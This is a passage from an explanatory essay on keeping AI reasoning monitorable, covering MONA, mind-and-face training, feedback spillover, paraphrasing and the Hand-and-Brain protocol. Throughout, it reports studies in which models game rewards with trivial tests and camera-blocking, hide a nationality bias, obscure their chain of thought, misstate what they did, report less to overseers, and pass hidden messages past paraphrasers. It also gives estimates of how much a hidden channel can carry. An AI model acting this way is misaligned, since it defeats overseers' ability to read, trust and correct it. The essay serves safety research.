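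*Do models say what they learn?* describes a related experiment with no monitor. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, to write its reasoning and a recommendation in a single response, and rewarded only the correct recommendation and the right format. In this version, the correct recommendation was to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American. The trained model followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where the model repeated the applicant's details.

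To locate the bias, the researchers then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning, and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Most of the bias was therefore already in the written reasoning, which gave apparently financial grounds for one conclusion or the other. For example, the model treated one applicant's $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern when he was Canadian and a serious risk when he was American.

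When the researchers trained models on other biases, such as age or occupation, the models came to mention the deciding factor somewhat more often if mentioning it had accompanied correct answers before training, and somewhat less often if it had accompanied wrong ones. This fits the explanation that training builds on existing habits, although the researchers call their work preliminary and used one model.

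These findings make it less likely that a developer can prevent covert reasoning just by keeping the monitor out of training. A reward for the outcome may be enough to cause it if the model is also reluctant to state the reason. The findings do not show that penalties are harmless, because the monitor in the loan experiment had so little to penalize that reversing its score could hardly have changed much. Rewarding an answer can also change the reasoning that leads to it within a single response.

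### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Another MONA experiment used a model that helps set the standard for its own work. Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote a program. A second model scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem the tests covered. The program earned a reward for the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This reward had ten times the weight of the reward for the tests.

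After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem that asked it to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct, so the scoring model did not penalize them. Later in training, the model's programs just returned a constant. The MONA model wrote more varied tests and sorted the list.

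Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but the programs written by the MONA-trained model did better on high-quality tests not used in training. Both models tried the easy-test strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The setup was somewhat artificial because Gemini could already solve such problems. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it to behave like a "bad programmer", which they believe affected how it explored and learned.

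The remaining experiment used an agent in a simple simulated world instead of a language model. The world was a grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the task. But if the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could push in both. Each box earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so a second box would make up for 100 extra steps, twice the maximum length of the task.

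*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) calculated the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, it cheated 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The approval was ideal because the researchers derived it from an agent that already did the task properly, and nobody would have such an agent in a real application.

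In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon, which is how far into the future rewards counted in training. Cheating became more common as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large errors, at some horizon it mostly succeeded without cheating. With no approval at all, it needed an even longer horizon, but cheated less than it did with very inaccurate approval.

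The next experiment applied MONA to an agent that always cheated. The agent stopped cheating and learned the intended behavior in about as many training steps as an agent trained from scratch. This suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from ever trying the bad strategy, because this agent already used it every time.

### When the approval depends on the outcome

A designer might want to improve the overseer's estimates by observing what happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues tried a cautious version of this in the loan task. They replaced the monitor's score with the reward that a fixed, untrained model earned when it made a decision from the summary. Because the fixed model was not learning, it could not develop a code with the summarizing step. The summarizing step still learned to sway the fixed model through tone, and nationality again influenced the decisions.

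They rank methods of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. This rules out plans that the overseer could judge but not carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the model continues, without observing what the model does next. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer plays out the task in the real world and rewards the action for the result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

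An overseer that consults a better forecaster can reintroduce rewards for the final outcome. Suppose the overseer relied on a prediction market, where traders bet on how much reward a loan summary will lead to. A trader who noticed the nationality hidden in the summary would bet on a high reward, and the price would rise. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

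Most designers will have to learn an approval function from data, and Heath made a first attempt in the camera world. He trained two simple predictors on sampled runs, one for the chance of intended behavior and one for the chance of cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval.

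These two figures do not show how much learned approval reduces performance. The 11.9% comes from a pilot with 1,536 training steps, whereas the original runs behind the 99.9% lasted about a million. Heath mostly ran each configuration once and thinks the agent was undertrained. He also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might improve the agent's performance, or it might bring the cheating back.

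### Cheating in a single step

MONA has no effect on a bad action that is rewarded immediately. In the programming task, once the tests exist, a model could take a single step to write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected result. A model could also flatter a user in a single reply. The growth component could persuade its overseer that doubtful contracts are sure to be renewed, and immediately earn approval for an inflated estimate.

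Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are usually easier to check than long strategies, and they advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A step short enough to be safe for a weak model may still let a much stronger one do serious damage, and they are uncertain how short the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

The evidence on collusion between separate agents is also incomplete. Farquhar and colleagues tested another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but left it out of their main results. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. During ordinary training, the agents tried cooperating, sometimes by signaling covertly, and earned more when they did. But the cooperation did not last, and they ended up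 competing as they did under MONA. The experiment therefore could not show whether MONA prevents lasting collusion.

### Good strategies that nobody foresees

Approval limits a model to strategies whose value the overseer can recognize in advance, so the model may miss good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have withheld approval, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn the move.

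The loss need not limit a model to its overseer's level. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the long-run reward an expert would earn from that point on, a model that perfectly optimizes the MONA objective does at least as well as the expert. At every step it can pick the best available action, even one the expert would not have chosen. If the approval reflects perfect play, MONA finds the best possible strategy. Both results assume far more exact approval than a human overseer could give, and the experiments don't show how much ability a model would lose under MONA on realistic work. The language models in those experiments took only two steps, in tasks the researchers had designed to reward cheating.

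In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for then-current systems. They expected that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and advised them to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer did not trust the monitor to catch them all.

Cheating has since become more common. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), modern agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves. This strengthens the case for changing how developers assign rewards, but less than it may seem. Hard-coding an answer can be a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't address. MIRI also reports that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, which a monitor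 can catch.

Some developers are doing the opposite and sharing the final reward more widely. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents, all running on the same model, and gave every agent the same credit for the team's result. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as a team of agents and 23.8% alone. In safety tests, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but as training went on, they reported problems to human overseers less often in two of three scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded such reports. They did not test that explanation, so their result does not establish that sharing a reward makes agents protect one another.

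Some methods also compromise between counting every later reward and counting none. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites research that identifies adding up later rewards as a main cause of reward hacking when a model scores each step. Crediting a step with the smallest later reward instead of the sum substantially reduced the problem. With this change, one very good score can't make up for a bad one. However, a summary that led to correct loan decisions would still earn more than one that led to wrong decisions, so this change alone would not remove the incentive to leak nationality.

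Another option is to reward agents for how well they exchange information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that three models trained this way improved on all seven collaboration tasks they had not practiced. This method also produced the highest overall scores of those compared, although training on outcomes still worked better for some combinations of model and task. A local reward like this need not make a system less capable, but someone must be able to score the step. That was possible in the toy environment used for training, where all the facts were known, but nobody can look up how fast the pump maker will grow.

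## Using separate models to think and to answer

When one model writes both its reasoning and its answer, a reward for the answer also shapes the reasoning, as happened with the model that learned to approve every Canadian loan applicant. Daniel Kokotajlo's shoggoth-and-face proposal, now called "mind and face", is meant to prevent this by giving the two jobs to separate models. For the pump maker, the mind would go through the accounts and the face would write the report. If the executives mark down reports that sound blunt, training should change how the face writes, but the mind can still note that the sales forecast is hopeless.

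The thinking model may be given the overall goal. Using separate models withholds from it only the part of the reward that comes from looking good, so that it has no incentive to hide what it is doing.

### Why sparing the reasoning is not enough

In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and lowered its reward whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. Skaf and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, also found that penalizing particular content in the reasoning can teach a model to disguise it. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

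The obvious alternative, penalizing only the answer, can also remove the penalized content from the reasoning, even though training never scores the reasoning directly. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) showed this effect in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* and call it feedback spillover.

### Two routes from the answer to the reasoning

Spillover follows from the policy gradient, the formula that reinforcement learning commonly uses to adjust a model's weights. Let *q* be the prompt, *c* the reasoning and *o* the answer. The model writes the reasoning with probability *π*(*c* | *q*) and then the answer with probability *π*(*o* | *q*, *c*), so the probability of the whole response is the product of the two. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For a reward *R*, training then moves the weights in the direction

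E[*R* ∇log *π*(*c* | *q*) + *R* ∇log *π*(*o* | *q*, *c*)].

Each ∇log term is the change in the weights that would make that piece of text more likely. The same *R* multiplies both terms, even if the grader read only the answer. Yan and Hewitt write the formula for individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their version also gives every token in a response the same credit, whether it belongs to the reasoning or the answer.

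Let *R* = *T* + *P*, where *T* rewards success at the task and *P* penalizes something in the answer. The penalty can affect the reasoning in two ways.

Conditional spillover happens because the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose the company gives each report 1 point, or 0 if it mentions that the chief executive wants the deal. When the reasoning mentions her wish, the report repeats it 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.4. When the reasoning omits her wish, the report mentions it only 10% of the time, for an average of 0.9. Training reinforces reasoning that scores above average, so the model learns to leave her wish out of its reasoning, even if the wish still determines the recommendation.

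Parametric spillover happens because the same weights produce both the thinking and the answer. The second term of the formula trains the model to avoid a subject in its answers, and this avoidance can generalize to everything the model writes.

Using separate models blocks the parametric route, because training the face no longer changes the weights that produce the reasoning. Drori and colleagues block the conditional route with reward targeting, which removes *P* from the term for the reasoning. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would then earn 1 point, so training would favor neither.

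| Training method | Reward applied to the reasoning | Does training the answer change the model that reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | *T* + *P* | Yes |
| Mind and face | *T* + *P* | No |
| Reward targeting | *T* | Yes |
| Both remedies | *T* | No |

Like MONA, reward targeting keeps a later score away from an earlier step, but the task reward still reaches that step. If *T* includes the executives' preference for a purchase, the mind will learn to argue for the purchase just as a single model would. Using both remedies removes the mind's incentive to hide this bias, but that helps only if somebody reads the reasoning and acts on it.

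### Three tests of the remedies

Drori and colleagues tested the remedies in three settings with small open models from the Qwen family, averaging ten runs for each result. In each setting, they rewarded the model for doing a task and penalized it for including certain content in its answer. They also checked the reasoning for that content but never trained on the result. They chose content connected with how the model solved the task, so if the model kept succeeding while the content disappeared from its reasoning, it was probably still doing what it no longer wrote about.

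In one setting, Qwen3-8B received a puzzle and a program that checked its answer. The researchers made the right answer random, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it in the program's code. They penalized either the word "verifier", their name for the program, or any talk of reading the code, as judged by another language model. Under either penalty, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning revealed the source less often. Combining separate models with reward targeting eliminated this spillover and kept the reward high.

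In an earlier version of this experiment, the smaller Qwen3-4B would state in its answer that it could not read the code while opening it in the same turn. The average success rate in these runs was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty, which might suggest that concealment lowers the success rate. But in one run with four times as much training, the success rate reached 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs, and the reasoning hardly mentioned the code. This is only one run, but it gives some reason to expect this loss to shrink with more training.

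In the mathematical setting, a 14-billion-parameter model had to find the derivative of a polynomial and factor it. A simpler example is factoring 3*x*² − 3 into 3(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). The penalty applied to the expanded form, 3*x*² − 3 in this example, and training removed that form from both the reasoning and the answer. The two remedies together brought most of it back at the same reward. The form's disappearance is weaker evidence of concealment here, because the prompt included worked examples of a method that doesn't require it. The model did not use that method before training, but it may have learned to do so, which could explain some of the disappearance.

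The remaining setting most closely resembles reasoning toward a wanted answer, and the remedies did badly in it. Qwen3-4B received questions with hints such as a professor's opinion, and the researchers randomized the correct answers so that only the hint revealed them. When they penalized mentions of the hint, the model kept using it but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. With either remedy alone, the reasoning still mentioned the hint, but the reward fell. With both, the reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as it did without any penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. Since the reward is the sum of success and penalty, a score near zero could mean that the answering model was wrong, or that it was correct but kept repeating what it had read about the hint.

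The paper's abstract calls the remedies a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning that they improve monitorability or performance without reducing the other. This was true in two of the three settings. The evidence for spillover is more consistent. Whenever the penalty on the answer took effect and task performance rose, the reasoning became less revealing, and the researchers did not have to search for settings where this happened.

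The results also support using the remedies together. In an early test, the team penalized the word "detector" in answers to a logic puzzle and used separate models without reward targeting. The word still appeared in the reasoning in some runs but disappeared in others. This fits the formula, because the mind's reward still included the penalty.

### When spillover leads to hiding

Some spillover is harmless, and Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) propose a way to predict when in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a study from Google DeepMind. They separate rewards on the text of the reasoning from rewards on the output, and ask whether any text could score well while accurately describing the computation that a good output requires. If no such text exists, the rewards conflict, and the model can earn both only by writing reasoning that misdescribes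 its computation. A rule that the model must reason in capital letters creates no conflict, because the model can use capitals to describe a plan to cheat. In tests with two tasks, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under other rewards.

Kaufmann and colleagues treat the two rewards as acting on different things, the text and the computation behind it. Spillover blurs this division because a penalty on the answer also unintentionally affects the reasoning text. Their test still helps decide when that matters. If the company penalizes jargon in the report, the mind may also stop using jargon, but a monitor loses little information. If the company penalizes any mention of the chief executive's wish but still rewards recommendations that satisfy her, the two rewards conflict.

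Conflicting rewards were harder to train on, which Kaufmann and colleagues attribute to models' strong initial tendency to reason openly. Drori and colleagues also found that models left out steps they did not need to write down. This is consistent with earlier findings that models struggle to hide their reasoning when a task is too hard to solve without writing it out.

### A face that misleads

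If the mind openly planned a deception and the face carried it out, the system as a whole would be deceptive, but the deception could be detected because the reasoning would not match the answer. abramdemski compares this to a child's diary. A child with no reason to think a parent reads the diary might record lies in it that the parent would otherwise never discover. The child might also leave the lies out, but a lie detector that works only sometimes is better than none.

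The same writer thinks the proposal makes a good scientific experiment but a doubtful safety method for deployed systems. Training teaches the mind to reason in ways that help a deceptive face succeed, even though it doesn't teach the mind to lie in its reasoning. If the developer later discards the face and trains the mind to behave well, some of that skill may survive where no one can read it. Training on the reasoning would destroy its value as a warning, so a developer who finds deception there has few options beyond discarding the model. Companies have a financial incentive to explain the finding away instead. Reward targeting answers part of this objection because it stops rewarding the mind for helping the face avoid the penalty, but the mind still benefits from deception wherever deception earns the task reward.

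The face may also misbehave on its own. A faulty reward could teach a separate face to exceed a word limit, as it taught Yan and Hewitt's models. A monitor that read only the mind's reasoning would find a sincere effort to be brief, so it has to compare that reasoning with the face's answer.

Another suggestion is to train only the mind and have it work through a weaker model that never changes, on the theory that this model would not carry out a bad plan it understood. The loan experiment gives reason for caution, because the summarizing step learned to sway a fixed model through tone alone, without presenting a plan that the model could refuse.

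### What the split costs, and who uses it

Two models take up more memory than one, and the face has to process all of the mind's reasoning again before it can write. This should at most double the total computation, since a developer could run both models side by side throughout. In the team's early experiments, which made no attempt to optimize, training two models of equal size took 30% longer than training one. A smaller face would need less memory and computation.

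A small face may struggle to interpret the mind's reasoning and may drop a qualification that was decisive in it. A single model can instead continue from its own half-finished notes. Training the mind and face together could solve this by making the mind's explanations clearer, but it could also lead the two models to develop a private shorthand. Kokotajlo's proposal places a paraphraser between them to guard against such a shorthand.

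No major developer appears to have reported training its models this way. OpenAI came closest in its 2025 post, which suggested that companies leave the reasoning unrestricted and have a separate model summarize or clean it up for users. Companies would then not have to penalize reasoning just because it is unfit to publish. But the model that reasons would still write the answer, so spillover could still occur by both routes.

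Companies have meanwhile had trouble following the simpler rule of not grading the reasoning. OpenAI found that some of its automated graders had read models' chains of thought during training, and Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* agrees with OpenAI that the company's accidental grading probably did little damage. The review says it is very plausible that spillover from ordinary training on answers matters more, and warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. Drori and colleagues have asked developers to measure spillover in their largest models and to account for it whenever they cite readable reasoning as evidence of safety.

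*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs only one model. An added training stage rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less revealing. The method reverses the strategy of keeping training pressure off the reasoning. It also does not target slant, because three pages of one-sided argument for buying the pump maker are highly informative about a recommendation to buy.

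All these methods depend on models doing their important reasoning in writing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects signs that this is changing, including OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought and is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. A face with this ability could plan a misleading report without writing the plan down, and, as abramdemski points out, so could a mind. An older model would therefore be a safer face, provided it can still understand what the mind has written.

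## Paraphrasing the messages between steps

Kokotajlo's proposal puts a paraphraser between the mind and the face in case the two develop a private code. Suppose the mind could write either "growth will probably be about 2%" or "we expect growth of roughly 2%" about the pump maker. Both sentences mean the same thing, so the mind could use the choice between them to signal to the face that the chief executive wants the deal. The paraphraser replaces whichever sentence the mind wrote with its own, so the face cannot tell which one the mind chose.

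The same defense can work inside a single model's chain of thought. A paraphraser rewords each stretch of reasoning, and the model continues from the reworded text without access to the original. This preserves the steps the model stated openly but removes any it encoded in its phrasing.

Designers usually choose a paraphraser weaker than the model whose messages it rewords. A paraphraser as capable as the sender might detect a code hidden in the messages and preserve it, whereas one that can't read the code will tend to scramble it. A weak model can often do this job well because rewording an answer is easier than working it out.

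### Measuring what gets through

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, devised a way to measure how well paraphrasing works. The models of the time did not appear to hide messages on their own, so the researchers built the best hiding methods they could and measured how much information survived paraphrasing.

In each trial, an encoder receives a user's question and a random string of bits, and writes an answer that hides the string. The paraphraser rewords the answer, and a decoder that knows the hiding method tries to recover the string from the reworded version. A judge scores the answer's quality before and after rewording, because nobody would use a paraphraser that ruins good answers, and training would eliminate a hiding method that produces bad ones.

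Let *n* be the length of the string in bits, so that there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and let *f* be the share of trials in which the decoder recovers the whole string. Roger and Greenblatt estimate the channel's capacity, the average number of bits that get through, as

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)).

The first term is the decoder's uncertainty before it reads the answer, and the other two are its uncertainty afterwards. The formula treats a wrong guess as equally likely to be any of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages.

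With 16 possible messages, *n* is 4. If the decoder is right half the time, the capacity is 4 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × log₂ 30, or about 1.05 bits. If it is right only one time in 16, it does no better than chance and the capacity is 0.

| How often the decoder is right | Bits that get through, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 16 (chance) | 0 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.05 |
| 9 in 10 | 3.14 |
| Always | 4 |

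A decoder that is right half the time gets only about a quarter of the information, because there is no way to tell which of its guesses are right. With long strings this penalty becomes relatively small, and the capacity approaches *f* × *n*. The estimate is somewhat low, since recovering three of the four bits counts as a complete failure. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other approximations and got similar results.

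### How much the paraphraser removed

In most of the tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded them. The questions came from AlpacaEval, a varied set of open-ended requests, and the algebra problems in AQuA. One version of the paraphraser received only the answer, while a "context-aware" version also received the user's question and an instruction to keep only what was relevant to it.

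Before rewording, some methods could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably harming it. After rewording, almost all of them conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt convert to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 English words). The only methods that conveyed more than 1 bit were those that damaged the answers most.

This limit severely restricts a model's ability to hide its reasoning. A single four-digit sales figure takes about 13 bits, so a model would need more than 4 kilobytes of text to pass one to itself. Hiding a calculation with dozens of intermediate results would be impractical. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that encoded reasoning would be mostly useless under these conditions.

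The limit is much less reassuring when the concern is leaking the goal. "The chief executive wants to buy" can be conveyed in one bit if both components have agreed on the signal, and a three-page valuation of about 9 kilobytes could carry 27 bits at the measured rate. Paraphrasing therefore needs to be combined with other restrictions, such as a cap on message length. If the growth component may send only a whole percentage from 0 to 7, its message can carry at most 3 bits, including the honest estimate.

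Some messages also survive in plain sight because the paraphraser doesn't recognize them as messages. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each independently notice an *n*-bit message with probability *q*. The message gets through when the decoder notices it and the paraphraser does not, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*), so the average leak is about *nq*(1 − *q*) bits. For a 30-bit message, that is 7.5 bits if each notices it half the time, and still 2.7 bits if each notices it 90% of the time.

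Roger and Greenblatt responded by having GPT-3.5 Turbo rate how suspicious each answer looked, from 0 to 1, and penalizing any answer that scored above 0.5. This ruled out the most blatant methods and reduced the leak, but an encoder that avoided suspicious answers still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser without incurring a penalty.

Even in a goal-blind system, the context-aware paraphraser may see the goal, because it needs the question to decide what is relevant, and the user's question may contain the wanted answer. If it is shown what the chief executive wants, it could drop an awkward qualification as irrelevant. It would be safer to give it only the subquestion that the sending component was answering.

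### The cost in quality, money and time

To measure quality, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-4 compare each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. On the open-ended requests, rewording reduced performance by 8%. On the algebra problems, the loss was very small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the judge rated how good the reasoning looked, regardless of whether the final answer was correct, so the algebra result doesn't show that rewording preserves accuracy.

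A paraphraser that has the question could ignore the answer and solve the problem itself, which would defeat the purpose of using a stronger model. This doesn't seem to have happened. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewordings kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers. They also did better than reasoning that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from scratch after receiving GPT-4's final answer as a hint.

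At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 Turbo reword everything GPT-4 wrote would have added 5% to the bill. It would also have added 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. A company that needs a valuation by next week can accept that delay more easily than a programmer waiting for an assistant to reply. These figures depend on the models' prices and speeds, so they are a poor guide to the added expense and delay with current models.

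Roger and Greenblatt expect paraphrasing to cause little loss of quality where a large model is valuable mainly for its insights, as in planning, medicine or law, and more where exact wording matters, as in poetry. They also worry that if the best model developers trust not to hide messages falls far behind the best model in use, the paraphraser may not understand what it is rewording. A weak paraphraser might, for example, drop a condition from the pump maker's growth estimate and turn it into a flat prediction.

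### Do models hide reasoning in their wording?

The bound on capacity limits what a model could hide but doesn't show whether any model tries. Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model can learn to hide information in its text. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo political questions from users whose leanings it could work out only through an intermediate calculation. When it answered directly, it agreed with the user 54% of the time. They then trained it on 2,000 examples in which a harmless-looking opening phrase stood for the result of the calculation. After that, it agreed 80% of the time, and nothing in its text revealed that it had considered the user's politics.

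An opening phrase picked at random did not help, so the improvement came from the hidden information rather than the extra words. The training failed in two of six runs, even though the researchers had supplied the code for hiding information. Inventing such a code would be harder for a model, because human writing contains almost no examples to imitate.

Ordinary training could still produce such a code. Developers reward correct answers and sometimes penalize the reasoning that leads to them, and Skaf and colleagues found that models disguised their reasoning under these conditions. Roger and Greenblatt also cite an earlier case outside language. CycleGAN, a program that converts images from one type to another and back, learned to hide faint information in the converted image, which let it reconstruct the original more accurately, although nobody had designed it to do this.

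Paraphrasing can test for such codes as well as remove them. If a model depends on information in its exact wording, rewording its reasoning should make its answers worse. Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran this check in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. According to Roger and Greenblatt, the study found that models solving mathematics and logic problems were not sensitive to the exact phrasing of their reasoning, so it is unlikely that the phrasing contained hidden steps.

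The check is harder to run on models trained to reason at length. When researchers tried rewording the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet while it worked, they found that interruption alone distracted it. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any rewording, lowered its accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems by 7%. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing would therefore not have shown that the model was using a code.

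The researchers avoided this problem by testing how rewording affected training. They took 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved math problems correctly, and had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. They then trained one copy of the base model, the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had not yet learned to reason at length, to imitate the reworded chains, and another to imitate the originals. If the original wording had carried necessary steps, the reworded chains would have had gaps in their arguments.

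The two copies scored almost the same on MATH. The same comparison in four weaker base models also showed little difference, though they all scored much lower. The researchers trained other copies to answer immediately or to count from 1 to 3,000 first. Both kinds did badly, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning and not just from having more text to compute with.

A paraphraser might fail to break a code if it always replaces a phrase with the same substitute, because the substitute carries the same signal and the trained copy can learn that instead. The researchers tried to prevent this by having the paraphraser standardize the style and vary its wording at random. They also reworded some chains of thought in separate pieces, which made the style less consistent. The copy trained on these did slightly worse, although the comparison is inexact because the researchers filtered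 the two sets of examples differently.

They put a rough upper limit on how much hidden reasoning could have contributed to accuracy. If paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any information hidden in the wording, that information contributed at most five times the accuracy lost. This limit was about 7 percentage points, whereas reasoning in writing improved accuracy by more than 50 points. The one-fifth figure is a judgment based on reading the paraphrases. The argument also assumes that the accuracy lost is proportional to the information destroyed, which may be wrong if a small amount of open reasoning provides most of the benefit.

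The result is good evidence that this model solved these problems through the reasoning it appeared to be using. But the model had little reason to hide anything when doing mathematics, and it had plenty of room to write. A harder test would use a model under pressure to be brief, or one that executives penalize for mentioning the chief executive's wish. There is also a slight chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized a related model's code and preserved it.

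A developer could probably reduce the loss from interruptions by training the model with the paraphraser in place, but the model could then also find signals that survive rewording. Roger and Greenblatt's bound does not cover that case, because they assumed the developer prepares the paraphraser after the sender has finished training. A developer who trains the two together would have to measure the capacity again afterwards.

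### Signals in the choice of content

Some information survives because the paraphraser lacks the skill to remove it. Roger and Greenblatt note that it may identify an example as a possible signal but fail to find an equally good replacement. It may also not understand a program's code well enough to tell which parts can be safely rearranged. They suggest penalizing senders for text that is hard to reword, for instance by expecting them to use the standard example of a phenomenon unless there is a reason to use another.

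A more basic problem is that a model can send a signal through its choices, such as which method it uses to solve a problem or which point of view it takes in a summary. Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues call this agentic steganography in *Hand and Brain*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. Even a more skilled paraphraser would have to leave these choices alone, because changing them would change the meaning.

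The point can be put in terms of entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. Let *X* be the text of a message and *S* its meaning. Since the text determines the meaning, the entropy of the text splits into two parts:

*H*(*X*) = *H*(*S*) + *H*(*X* | *S*).

*H*(*X* | *S*) measures how much the wording can vary for a given meaning, and a perfect paraphraser removes any signal carried by that variation. It still passes on any signal carried by the choice of meaning, which *H*(*S*) measures. Suppose the growth component could reasonably base its estimate on contracts, past sales, the wider market or the order book. If the four are equally likely, its choice can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however thoroughly the paraphraser rewords the result.

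In practice, wording and meaning are hard to separate. The loan summaries conveyed nationality through their tone, and a faithful paraphraser might well have kept that tone because it is part of a message's meaning.

Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested paraphrasing on four systems they had built to send signals of this kind. One was a synthetic system for hard mathematical problems, which let them measure the capacity exactly. The other three were 7-billion-parameter models trained to send signals through their choices in summaries, programs and short stories. In every case where the researchers could measure the effect, paraphrasing failed to remove the signals.

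Their alternative takes the choices away from the model that might be sending signals. They pair a strong model that they don't trust, the brain, with a small trusted model, the hand. Wherever the brain would decide how to proceed, the hand writes the first few words of the next passage and the brain continues from there. The hand has never had access to the secret message, so the direction it picks cannot depend on that message. The hand has to be goal-blind, in the same sense as other components, because if it has read the chief executive's request, it can pass her wish on through its own choices.

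In the mathematical system, the protocol cut the capacity from 2.13 bits per decision to 0.08, with an accuracy of 96%. The result held across four different hands. One decision could previously convey roughly as much as a free choice among four options, and a sender would now need about 27 decisions to convey the same amount. But a yes-or-no message needs only one bit, which 13 decisions could in principle supply, and a long analysis can easily contain that many.

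The evidence from the three trained models is weaker. Krzyzanowski and colleagues report that accuracy fell only slightly and that the decoder's error rate was above zero. If the error rate were 50% on each bit, nothing would get through, but a sender can overcome occasional errors by repeating the message. The protection the protocol gave these models therefore depends on how high the error rate was.

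The protocol also lets the weaker model choose the approach, though in difficult work that may be the step that most needs a strong model. A small hand might begin the valuation from past sales when the pump maker's prospects depend on one contract. The brain would then have to work from a poor starting point. Mathematical problems often have several workable methods, so a designer can't use high accuracy on them to estimate how large this loss would be in other work.

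The protocol might still help with a problem it wasn't designed for. Miao and colleagues' AI analysts had no secret code, but their choices of what to try next slanted their findings. Having a part of the system that doesn't know the goal choose the next analysis could interrupt this process, though Krzyzanowski and colleagues did not test the protocol for this purpose.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

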